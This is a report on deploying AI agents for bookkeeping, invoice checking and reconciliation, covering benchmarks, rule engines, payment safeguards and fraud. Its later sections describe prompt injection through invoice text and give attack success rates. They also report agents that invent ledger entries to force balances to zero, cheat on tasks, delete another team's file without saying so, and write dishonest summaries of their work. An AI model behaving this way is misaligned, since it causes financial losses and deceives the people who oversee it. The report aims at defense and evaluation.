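An invented entry often creates a new problem the next month. Suppose an agent writes off $100 that a customer failed to pay, to bring the customer's account to zero. A month later, the customer notices the mistake and sends the $100. The ledger no longer has an unpaid invoice to match it, so the agent has an unexplained payment and may invent another entry to clear it.

These results are outdated because they come from mid-2025 models, and today's are far better. Newer tests that cover long periods measure other skills. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) puts 11 models in charge of a simulated lending company with $15 million in cash, over a period long enough to include a recession. The agents decide how to raise and allocate money, but their bookkeeping isn't graded. *Priced, not passed* (2026) covers a full fiscal year of a fictional Brazilian company, but its agents audit finished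 books instead of closing them month by month.

Neither test shows whether a current agent would still drift over a year. A company could find out by giving an agent a test copy of its books from a year ago and having it close several months in a row without anyone correcting its work. Comparing each month's balances with those the company's accountants produced would show whether the errors grow.

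### What the tests leave out

Benchmarks need tasks with clear answers, but much accounting work doesn't have clear answers. Benchek and colleagues checked that each of their tasks had a single defensible answer. Tumpati and colleagues fixed the accounting policies in advance and left out judgments about materiality, which is whether a difference is large enough to matter to anyone who relies on the accounts. But if customers owe a company $250,000, one accountant might expect 2% to go unpaid and set aside $5,000, while another might expect 4% and set aside $10,000. Both might have good reasons, and a test with one correct answer can't show whether an agent can justify its choice.

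The documents are also easier to read than real ones. *FinBalance* uses clean text, without the missing pages, handwriting and inconsistent names that a bookkeeper deals with. APEX-Accounting leaves out tax, work in several currencies and the combined accounts of company groups.

The most important thing these tests leave out is asking a colleague when evidence is missing. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to ask for clarification or refuse. Their list of failure types includes failing to ask, but none of the 74 runs got that label, perhaps partly because those tasks were removed. In *FinBalance*, a model can report a contradiction but can't ask the supplier which document is right.

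In the law-firm run, the firm kept its files on two other clients' cases outside the system. Muse Spark 1.1 noticed this and said in its final answer that its conclusion depended on a review of those files. It had nobody to ask for them, so it stopped there. An accountant at the firm would have requested the files before signing off on the reconciliation.

A good test of this skill would include some tasks with a missing document and some with everything the agent needs. It would count both unnecessary questions and failures to ask. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by asking about everything, which would leave a person doing much of the work. As with checking invoices, the right balance depends on how much work a question creates and how much harm a wrong guess would do. If a customer deducts $100 without explanation, the agent should almost always ask.

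## Which parts of the work should fixed rules do?

A company can split a billing task between a language model and fixed rules, meaning ordinary program logic. The rules can do the parts that have one right answer, such as adding up an invoice, while the model does the parts that need reading or judgment. The best split depends on how each of them fails.

### The case for rules

Gould argues in *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problems?* that most accounting is calculator work that needs certainty. Debits must equal credits, and totals must equal the sum of their parts. A correct program gets this right every time, while a model with 99.9% accuracy would get 10 records wrong in a ledger of 10,000. Agents repeat many of their mistakes, so Gould's claim that such errors are essentially random is doubtful, but an error that recurs every month is hardly better than a random one.

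A model can avoid arithmetic errors by leaving the calculations to a program. *LAVA* (2026) describes a system for auditing financial documents in which one model writes a formula, a second model compares the formula with the rule it should express, and Python computes the result. The arithmetic is then reliable, but the formula may still be wrong. When GPT-5.6 Sol subtracted the out-of-order rooms from its room-nights, a calculator would not have prevented the error, because the formula itself was wrong.

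Rules also help when there are many conditions to keep track of. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) ran simulated interviews in which each answer affects the outcome. A model that applied the rules from its own instructions got at least 58 of 60 interviews right when they had up to 48 questions, but only 39 of 60 with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. When a program applied the rules and the model handled only the language, all 770 runs were right. The program added little on small jobs. On a simple review of five documents, a model alone got all 12 runs right for less than half of what it cost with the program.

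### The case against them

A rule that expects the total in the bottom right corner of an invoice fails when a supplier moves it.

*Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) cites an older system for reading Spanish electricity bills, whose precision was 91.86% on layouts from its training data and 67.20% on new ones. That system was a trained classifier, but it depended on the layout much as handwritten rules do. Gómez and Sánchez gave two language models a few examples from some layouts and tested them on others. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 97.6% and Mistral-small 96.1% on F1, a measure that counts both missed fields and wrong ones. Both models are now old, and the bills were synthetic.

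Many companies will therefore want to use both. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) divides the work by the kind of data. Fixed rules determine which price catalog applies on a given date, whether a billing code exists, whether the claim exceeds the maximum count and whether two codes exclude each other. The model judges only whether the written notes support the claim. For the supplier who billed 100 units at $52, a similar division might look like this:

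| Question | Use |
| --- | --- |
| Has the company already recorded this supplier's invoice number? | Fixed rule |
| Do the lines and tax add up to the total? | Fixed rule |
| Do the quantity and price match the order and the delivery? | Fixed rule |
| Did someone agree to $52 in an email? | Model |
| What should the letter to the supplier say? | Model |

The match itself (the three-way match) is a comparison of numbers. A model is more useful for finding out why the match failed.

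### Pricing mistakes in fines

The most detailed comparison of agents and rules in accounting is a November 2026 study of a test called malha. In *Priced, not passed*, Caio and Matheus Theodoro invented a set of Brazilian companies and generated a year of records for each. The records included electronic invoices, journal entries, monthly balances, tax filings and, in later versions, scanned documents. They planted defects and recalculated the figures that depended on them to keep the books consistent.

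The test began with 15 kinds of defect. A program can find 11 of them, such as an entry posted twice, by checking the records against each other. The other four require judgment, such as a personal expense recorded as a business cost. The researchers later added four more that show only on scanned pages, such as a January delivery stamp on a December invoice.

Each agent or program audits the records and reports the defects it finds. The test then converts its mistakes into Brazilian reais (R$):

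```text
loss = expected cost of missed defects + R$250 × number of false alarms
```

The cost of a missed defect follows Brazilian law. Some formal errors cost 0.5% of the company's annual revenue, and errors in reported transactions cost 5% of the transaction's value, up to 1% of revenue. For most defects that call for judgment, the expected cost is

```text
p × 1.75 × v
```

where v is the amount involved, 1.75 covers that amount plus a 75% fine, and p is the chance that the tax authority takes action. The researchers' main setting for p is 15%.

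Missing a R$40,000 defect of this kind therefore costs 0.15 × 1.75 × R$40,000 = R$10,500, as much as 42 false alarms. Missing a R$400 defect costs R$105, less than half as much as a false alarm. A test that only counted errors would treat the two misses as equal, and couldn't show whether a cautious auditor is cheaper than one that flags everything. But the result depends on p and the price of a false alarm, and the researchers assumed both.

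### Agents against a rules engine

In the first study, two agents audited 30 companies three times each. With no audit, the average loss was R$24,360 per company. DeepSeek V4 Pro reduced it to R$13,955 and a Gemini model to R$12,331, but a plain rules engine reduced it further, to R$9,140. The difference between the Gemini model and the rules engine could be due to chance.

The Gemini model found 58% of the defects that call for judgment, none of which the engine could detect. It also found 58% of the defects that a program can detect, but the engine found 93% of those. The agents had the engine as one of their tools, but in 38% to 42% of runs they used up all 60 tool calls without reporting anything. A company that wants a check done every time should therefore have the harness run it.

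These figures are unreliable because of a data leak. The agents could open a file that revealed the kinds of defect planted in each company, and they read it in most of the runs the researchers inspected. The leak probably helped the agents. When the researchers ran another model, GLM-5.3 Flash, on a different set of companies, its average loss was R$23,987 with the file available and R$35,155 without it.

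In the second study, the rules engine ran automatically before each agent started, and the agent could add to the engine's findings. The agents also had better tools for searching the records. On 30 new companies with clean scans, the best agent's loss was R$5,699, compared with R$15,719 for the engine alone.

But the engine improved too when the researchers gave it four more rules and text extracted from the scans by optical character recognition (OCR). Its loss fell to R$108. The improved engine had a lower average loss than every agent at all three levels of scan quality, though its lead over the best agent on the worst scans could be due to chance.

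The R$108 figure makes the rules look better than they would on real books. The researchers wrote the four rules after seeing what agents had missed in the same companies. The rules also match keywords used by the program that planted the defects, and real bookkeeping mistakes don't contain such keywords so reliably.

### A model that only reads

The third study used 60 newly generated companies, each with 20 scans. The researchers kept the number equal because, in the earlier set, companies with more defects on scanned pages also had more scans, so the number of scans could have revealed the defects. The table shows average losses when the scans were poor. Both agents used GLM-5.3 Flash and could look at the page images.

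| Method | Average loss per company |
| --- | --- |
| No audit | R$26,430 |
| Basic rules, then an agent | R$7,458 |
| Improved rules with OCR | R$4,514 |
| Improved rules with OCR, then an agent | R$3,835 |
| Improved rules with OCR on straightened, cleaned images | R$2,059 |
| Improved rules with pages transcribed by the model | R$682 |

The cheapest method used the model only to transcribe each page and left the auditing to the rules. With these transcripts, the rules found 121 of the 123 defects, as many as they found with perfect text. This method cost less than adding the agent's findings in 54 of the 60 companies, and the same in the other six.

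Adding the agent's findings to the improved rules lowered the average loss by R$679 per company, a difference that could be due to chance. The findings included 9 real defects and 123 false alarms, and they made the result worse in 45 of the 60 companies. Catching the 9 defects avoided about R$71,500 of expected costs in total, so the findings save money only if dismissing a false alarm costs less than R$581 (R$71,500 divided by 123). At R$1,500 per false alarm, the higher of the two costs the researchers tried, the agent raised the average loss by R$1,883.

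The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent. The researchers told it that rejected findings carried no penalty, which may have encouraged false alarms, and nobody checked those by hand. The agent also saw the pages at lower resolution and had only 25 tool calls. The researchers tested one inexpensive model once per company, so a stronger model might do much better. On the other hand, real scans may be harder to transcribe than the ones in this test.

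### A date format the rules didn't know

The researchers also tested the rules on evidence that the rules' author hadn't foreseen. They generated 30 more companies and changed how four kinds of defect appeared in the documents. The agent's average loss on these companies was R$7,912, compared with R$15,426 for the improved rules.

The agent's whole advantage came from the delivery stamps, which now gave the month as a word instead of a number. The rules could read only the old format, so they found none of the 15 late deliveries, while the agent found all 15. The researchers had changed the wording for the other three kinds of defect, and the agent found 20 of those 45 defects while the rules found none. But without the delivery stamps, the agent's average loss was R$927 higher than the rules', because it missed some ordinary defects and raised more false alarms. That difference could also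 be due to chance.

A programmer could add the new date format in minutes, but only after learning that the rules had failed. The rules produced no warning because they handled unreadable stamps the same way as stamps without a problem. If they had flagged every unreadable date, a person or a model could have dealt with the 15 stamps. This safeguard is easy to add to any rule that reads documents.

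The study doesn't settle whether agents can beat good rules, and the researchers call all of it exploratory. Before generating the third set of companies, they had committed to treating its results as confirmatory only if their answer-checking program could verify every planted defect. It verified 121 of 123. They also retracted two claims from earlier drafts that didn't hold up on the third set. One was that an agent that could see the page images did better than basic OCR rules on poor scans. The other was that this agent was better at finding defects on scanned pages than the same model without images.

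For invoice processing, a reasonable starting point is to have a model read the documents, have fixed rules do the comparisons, and add the model's own findings only where someone can easily dismiss false alarms.

### Letting either one stop a payment

Rules and models can also work as independent checks on the same payment. Handschuh and colleagues describe a design in which the rules and the model each choose to release, hold or block a payment, and the stricter choice applies. For example, if the rules hold any payment above $5,000, the model can't release it, but it can hold or block a smaller payment if the accompanying message looks wrong.

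They report results from a hackathon entry that used this design with a small open model. Of 500 synthetic invoices, 300 should not have been paid. The model alone paid 178 of them, the code checks alone paid 89, and the combination paid none. The combination also held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held 2.

The perfect score probably overstates performance, because the team had added more checks by then. In an earlier blind test on 600 invoices that should not have been paid, the model alone let 337 through, the checks alone let 174 through, and the two combined let 29 through. If their mistakes had been independent, about 98 would have got through, so the model and the checks were catching different problems. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the team's files and didn't rerun the test.

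The design works only if the system holds a payment whenever the model gives no usable answer. Handschuh and colleagues found one system that recorded "yes" when it couldn't reach the model it consulted, and another that recorded an unreadable reply as "clean". A system with mistakes like these would approve payments during an outage. Holding every payment would cause delays, so a company might let the rules alone decide small, routine payments until the model is back.

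In reconciliation, a model can suggest explanations for a mismatch, and fixed rules can test them. In another example, a ledger shows 12,340 francs and the bank shows 12,300. A model suggested five causes, and a rule rejected any whose amount wasn't 40 francs. Four passed, including a deposit missing from the ledger, which would make the bank balance higher than the ledger balance, not lower. A second rule that checked the direction of the difference would have rejected it. The agent then asks a person about the remaining suggestions instead of posting an entry just because its amount fits.

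### Limiting the damage

Some of the agent's mistakes will pass every check, so the software should also limit what they can do.

**Drafts.** The agent saves a bill as a draft, and the harness runs the checks on that saved record. If they pass, the harness posts the record without letting the agent change it. Checking what the agent plans to post is weaker, because the agent may post something else. If a check fails, the harness stops and keeps the draft with the reason. It shouldn't let the agent keep adjusting the figures to make the checks pass. FinBalance's feedback on mismatched totals posed a similar danger because it made models worse at noticing contradictory documents.

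A company needs a limit on each payment and a limit on the daily total, and the harness or the bank should enforce both. With only a $5,000 limit on each payment, an agent could make 100 payments of $4,750 and send out $475,000.

**Unique keys.** Suppose the agent sends a supplier $4,750 and the connection times out. It checks the list of payments, finds nothing and pays again. But the first request was only delayed, and it goes through a minute later, so the supplier is paid twice. Checking the list first can't prevent this, because a delayed request looks the same as a lost one until it goes through.

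*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 simulated tasks with failures of this kind. When a check could reveal what had happened, the strongest models repeated an action in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

The remedy is to send the same unique key (an idempotency key) with a request and every retry. In its documentation page *Idempotent requests*, the payment company Stripe explains that it stores the result of the first request with a given key. If the same key arrives again, Stripe returns the stored result instead of acting twice, or returns an error if the details have changed. In Li's experiment, offering keys for every action that changes records reduced duplicates from 28% of runs to 4%. The remaining duplicates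 happened because an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry, so the harness should attach the key itself.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's ID, the type of action, its content and the time period. That works for quick retries, but if another agent tries again the next day, the key is different and the supplier gets paid twice. A key made from the supplier, the invoice number and the installment would stay the same.

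Keys also expire. Stripe may delete them after 24 hours, and *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for connecting agents to business software, uses a 24-hour window by default. If a supplier emails the same invoice again a week later, the key won't prevent a duplicate, so the accounting system also needs a permanent rule against recording or paying the same invoice from a supplier twice.

**Reversing entries.** If the agent posts the full $5,200 instead of $4,750, a bookkeeper doesn't delete the bill. They cancel it with an opposite entry, then post the correct one:

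| Entry | Debit | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong bill | Received but not billed $5,200 | Accounts Payable $5,200 |
| Reversal | Accounts Payable $5,200 | Received but not billed $5,200 |
| Correct bill | Received but not billed $4,750 | Accounts Payable $4,750 |

The original entry, its reversal and the corrected entry all stay in the ledger, so anyone can see what happened. An agent can post reversals too, but each should name the entry it cancels, and the software should block a second reversal of the same entry.

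Reversing an accounting entry corrects the books but does not undo a payment already made. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged.

### Invoices that need no reading

In malha, transcribing the pages well removed most of the losses from poor scans. Suppliers can make that step unnecessary by sending structured electronic invoices, which are files with a labeled field for each quantity, price and tax amount that accounting software can load directly. Gould, a vice president at Circit, sees shared standards like this as a better investment than larger models. Circit sells software for collecting audit evidence, so Gould has an interest in that view, but the malha results are consistent with it.

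The European standard EN 16931 defines which data an invoice must contain. Peppol, a network businesses use to exchange invoices, bases its own invoice format on it. According to *XRechnung vs Peppol BIS Billing 3.0* (2026), by the Slovak software company ARLing, the standard includes 24 rules on calculation and consistency. Software can use these rules to reject an invoice that doesn't add up before an agent sees it.

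Governments are making these invoices compulsory, mainly to collect value-added tax (VAT). The European Commission's *Adoption of the VAT in the Digital Age package* (2025) announced reforms, known as ViDA, that take effect in stages until January 2035. *ViDA and VAT modernisation*, from the Irish tax authority, Revenue, explains that EU countries have been able to introduce domestic e-invoicing under these rules since April 2025, and they have chosen different dates.

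Salvador (2026) reports in *France moves business invoicing beyond the emailed PDF* that an ordinary PDF attached to an email no longer meets French invoicing requirements. ARLing's *E-Invoicing Mandatory Dates in Germany and Slovakia* (2026) describes the same distinction for Germany and Slovakia. The later EU-wide dates come from Grant Thornton's *ViDA and digital reporting* and a summary by VATupdate (2025).

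| Date | Where | What changes | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1, 2025 | Germany | All businesses must be able to receive e-invoices | ARLing |
| September 1, 2026 | France | Businesses covered by the reform must be able to receive them, and larger ones must issue them | Salvador |
| January 1, 2027 | Slovakia | Domestic sales between VAT-registered businesses require them | ARLing |
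| September 1, 2027 | France | Small and medium-sized businesses must issue them | Salvador |
| January 1, 2028 | Germany | Final deadline for all businesses to issue them to other businesses | ARLing |
| July 1, 2030 | EU | E-invoices become the default, due within 10 days of the sale and with data reported to tax authorities | Grant Thornton |
| January 1, 2035 | EU | National systems that were running before 2024 must meet the EU standard | VATupdate |

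The 2030 requirement applies to sales between businesses in different EU countries, so for years a company's agent will still receive PDFs from some suppliers and structured files from others.

The changeover also takes a lot of work. EDITEL (2026), which sells e-invoicing services, points out that companies have to build each country's rules into their existing ERP and accounting systems. In *VAT in the Digital Age* (2025), Accountancy Europe, the profession's European association, expects many tax authorities and businesses to find this difficult, especially smaller firms. In July 2025, VATupdate (2025) listed questions that officials were still discussing, including invoices that combine a PDF with structured data, and how to link related documents.

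Links between documents matter to an agent because a valid invoice can still be for the wrong amount. The supplier's invoice for 100 units at $52 would pass all 24 calculation rules, since 100 × $52 is $5,200. Without using a model, software can compare the invoice with the order and the receiving record if the invoice includes the right order number and the warehouse has recorded the delivery correctly. But the agent would still have to ask the supplier about the missing units and the price.

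## What about fraud, hidden instructions and agents that cut corners?

Benchmarks such as DualEntry's and APEX-Accounting include some documents with planted mistakes, but none designed to steal money or take control of the agent. A high score therefore doesn't show how often an agent would pay a criminal. It also may not show whether the agent broke a rule while reaching its answer, because many graders check only the result.

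An error-free trial on a company's own invoices is evidence only about similar invoices, and a forged invoice isn't similar because someone designed it to get paid. A criminal can also try again after a failure, and can send a forgery that works to other companies. If each forgery has a 0.5% chance of fooling an agent and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

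### Invoice fraud

Criminals were stealing from accounts payable departments long before AI agents existed. The three-way match stops some of their methods but not others:

| Fraud | What the criminal does | Result of a three-way match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False supplier | Bills for something nobody ordered | Fails, unless someone inside the company created an order |
| Duplicate bill | Sends a paid invoice again under a new number | Fails if the software tracks how much of the order it has already billed |
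| Forged bank details | Poses as a real supplier and gives a new account number | Passes |

Services are easier to fake than goods because a false consulting bill only has to match an order or get past whoever approves it.

Forged bank details are the most dangerous of the three for an agent that otherwise works well. Suppose the company owes a supplier $4,750 for the 95 units it received. Before the payment date, a criminal posing as the supplier emails the company new bank details. The order, the delivery and the bill are genuine, and the agent handles them correctly, but it then pays the $4,750 to the criminal. The ledger shows a settled debt and the bank statement shows a matching payment, so reconciling them reveals nothing wrong. The company learns of the theft when the supplier asks for its money.

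The FBI counts this as business email compromise, in which criminals break into or imitate a business email account to obtain a payment. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts reported losses for 2025 at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud at $8.6 billion. CyberScoop reports that most of the money went by wire transfer. The total includes other scams, such as emails impersonating a chief executive, and excludes unreported losses, so it is only a rough guide to invoice fraud.

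The FBI also counted AI-enabled fraud separately for the first time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, victims reported 22,364 cases in 2025 and lost nearly $893 million, about $40,000 per case. The category covers criminals using AI against any kind of victim.

An agent has some advantages over a clerk in catching fraud. It can compare the bank account number on every invoice with the one the company paid last time, and it doesn't get tired at the end of the month. But a clerk who has dealt with a supplier for years may notice that an email sounds wrong, and a company loses that check when it hands the work to an agent.

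### Hidden instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text in a document so that an agent treats it as an instruction. This is possible because a model receives the company's instructions, the task and the supplier's documents together as text. Developers train models to give the company's instructions priority, but nothing in the model strictly prevents it from obeying a sentence in an invoice. A person may never see that sentence, since software can read text that isn't visible on the page. Billing agents are especially exposed because much of their work is reading what outsiders send.

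A model that ignores every instruction in a supplier's documents could still believe a forged email about a bank account, because the email contains a false fact rather than a prompt injection. Resistance to prompt injection is therefore weak evidence of resistance to ordinary fraud.

AI developers publish their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and The Decoder those for later Claude models:

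| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate for attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
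| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | – | 0% |

Attack success rates for the same model ranged from 0% to 78.6%, depending on how the model worked and how many attempts the attacker had. A company should therefore ask for results from a setting close to its own, with many attempts allowed. The two screen-control results without safeguards, 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200, also show that attempts aren't independent. If they were, 200 attempts at 17.8% each would almost always succeed at least once, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

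Newer models are much more resistant to hidden instructions. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, as its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. But even with a perfect result on the 129 browser scenarios, the true attack success rate could be as high as 2.3% if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, and a real attacker would look for something the sample missed.

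Other tests give much worse results. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight models as business agents in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every leading model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal's company, Alice, sells AI security services, so it benefits from alarming results. The choice of attacks and the definition of success probably also explain some of the difference from the developers' figures. Neither set of figures measures the risk for a billing agent with its own tools and limits.

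Successful attacks can also be hard to notice. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Of more than 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To find out whether its agent has been attacked, a company has to check the bank's records and the harness's log of tool calls, because the agent's summary may leave out a fraudulent payment.

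According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A company should therefore arrange its payments so that a successful injection does little damage.

### Defenses and what they leave open

**Separating data from instructions.** A company can have suppliers' documents read by a model that has no tools and returns only fixed fields, such as the invoice number, quantity and price. The harness checks these fields and passes them to the agent that posts bills. A hidden instruction might still mislead the first model, but that model can't post or pay anything, and a field that accepts only numbers can't pass the instruction on to the agent. Structured electronic invoices help for the same reason, though they can include free-text notes.

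False data can still get through, because a forged account number fits the field for account numbers. Some questions also need more than a number as an answer, such as whether someone in purchasing agreed to a price of $52. If the reading model answers in its own words, its answer can carry an attacker's instruction to the next agent. It would be safer for the model to return only yes or no and the email it relied on, and for the harness to check that the email came from inside the company.

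**Approved payee lists.** The harness or the bank pays only accounts on a list that the agent can't change, so an agent that follows the instructions in a malicious invoice still can't send money to an unknown account.

An agent that can pay only suppliers on an approved list can still pay a real supplier twice or pay too much, so the company also needs amount limits. The list also doesn't help if a false supplier is already on it. Because criminals have to get their account onto the list to be paid, the company has to protect the process of adding accounts at least as well as the payments.

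**Confirming bank changes by phone.** When a supplier asks for payment to a new account, someone calls the supplier on a phone number the company already had, because the number in the request may belong to a criminal. If the call costs $15 in staff time and a forged change would divert one $4,750 payment, the call is worth making when more than about one change in 317 is forged. The threshold is lower in practice because a forged change often diverts several payments before anyone notices.

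The check depends on the stored phone number, so a company should confirm changes to contact details in the same way. A new supplier has no stored number, so someone has to find one in a contract or a public register. The call can't expose a dishonest employee at the supplier who gives their own bank account. If an agent arranges the confirmation, the harness should keep the old account in place until a person or the bank records the result. Otherwise the only evidence of the call might be the agent's statement that it happened.

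Each of these defenses works outside the model, so it still applies when the model misbehaves. Dang's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* describes a test by Cogent, a security company. The researchers told five leading models to cheat, and a single fixed policy on tool calls reduced successful cheating by about 79%. Some cheating still succeeded, because a policy blocks only the actions it covers.

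### Agents that cut corners

An agent can also cause losses when nobody is attacking it. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cheating on a task to satisfy an automatic check. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the results:

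| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts cases where an agent tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. An accounting agent that has to clear old unmatched payments could similarly write off items that a colleague is still investigating.

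The differences at the top of the table are less certain than they look. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, and a company choosing a model should take it into account. But it shouldn't choose on this basis alone. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates, but Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection in the same tracker.

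Government testers also find cheating common. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses another model to check the records of each run for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that model may miss cases.

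Some models also give dishonest reports of their own work, though newer ones may do so much less. Digital Applied (2026) cites the system card for Claude Fable 5, in which that model gave dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the 4.6% rate applied to reconciliation reports, a company that reconciles 200 accounts each month would get about nine dishonest ones. This is only an illustration, because the test measured summaries of code.

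### Do these tests apply to accounting?

The cheating rates probably don't apply to accounting work. Most of the tests involve software or cybersecurity, and an agent can cheat only where the task offers a shortcut. An invoice that matches its order exactly gives an agent little reason to cheat, so a 4.1% rate in Gray Swan's scenarios doesn't mean an agent would make 41 dishonest entries in 1,000 invoices.

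The behavior is more likely to carry over, especially to reconciliation. Reconciliation automatically checks that two balances agree, and an agent can pass that check with a false entry, as models in AccountingBench did. The wording of the task may matter too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Telling an agent to continue until the difference is zero is similar. A company could instead tell the agent that the task is finished once it has explained each difference or listed it as unexplained.

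Cheating can also spoil a company's own trial. The US standards agency NIST describes agents that solve a test by finding information they wouldn't have in the real setting. An agent tested on a month-end close from last year could look up the finished ledger, much as the agents in malha opened a file that revealed the planted defects. The company should remove later entries, comments and reports from the test copy, and read some of the agent's tool calls to see where its answers came from.

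Evidence from real use is weak. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, sorted by a language model. The site classes 43.4% of the reports as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking. It rates 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because we don't know how many tasks went well. They do suggest that users complain more often about agents doing more than they were asked than about outright cheating. In billing, such an agent might correct a supplier's record while processing an invoice.

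### A second agent as the checker

Many companies will want a second agent to check the first, since it costs less than a person and can look at every invoice. The best evidence on whether this works comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with teams on the same tasks. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight others.

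In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to do both, then measured the share of cases each program caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, that share was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by a team of agents than for those built by a single agent. With Claude Opus 4.7, it was 36 points lower.

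Much of the gap came from what the researchers call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they found fewer harmful results. When they found one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Each agent had done its assigned part, but none was assigned to check the whole program.

The researchers then changed how the team worked. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of cases caught compared with the ordinary team, averaged over five models. The last column shows how much of the increase remained after they accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

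| Arrangement | Improvement, in points | Remaining improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both the lead and the document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight agents, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. Most of the benefit of having a safety lead disappears in the last column, so the role seems to have worked by getting someone to test and repair the program. The document, by contrast, hardly changed how often agents tested anything, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious.

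Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested separate reviewers, agents reviewing each other and reviews by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In every version, the reviewer approved or rejected one agent's part of the work. Most companies would probably set up an invoice checker the same way.

The results are less clear outside the sepsis task. In a second task, on recommending news articles, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. All five were Claude models, and another model identified the behaviors from the records. The size of the gap also didn't follow the models' general ability, so a company has to test the team of agents together because it can't infer the team's behavior from tests of a single agent.

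For billing, the study suggests making the checker responsible for more than whether the bill matches the order. It should check that the company is about to pay the right amount to a genuine supplier for something it received, and it should have access to every relevant record. It also needs the authority to stop a payment. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, the safety lead could change anything, but a checker that can edit bills could create the kind of error it is supposed to catch, which conflicts with segregation of duties. The experiment doesn't show whether the power to stop a payment is enough by itself.

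The same attack can also fool a checker. If a malicious invoice has a 2% chance of fooling each of two agents, and those chances are independent, it will fool both only 0.04% of the time. If the agents use the same model and read the same document, the figure could be close to 2%. The checker should therefore use the order, the receiving record and the approved payee list where it can, and receive only the extracted fields of the supplier's invoice. Using a model from another developer may help, though different models sometimes make the same mistake.

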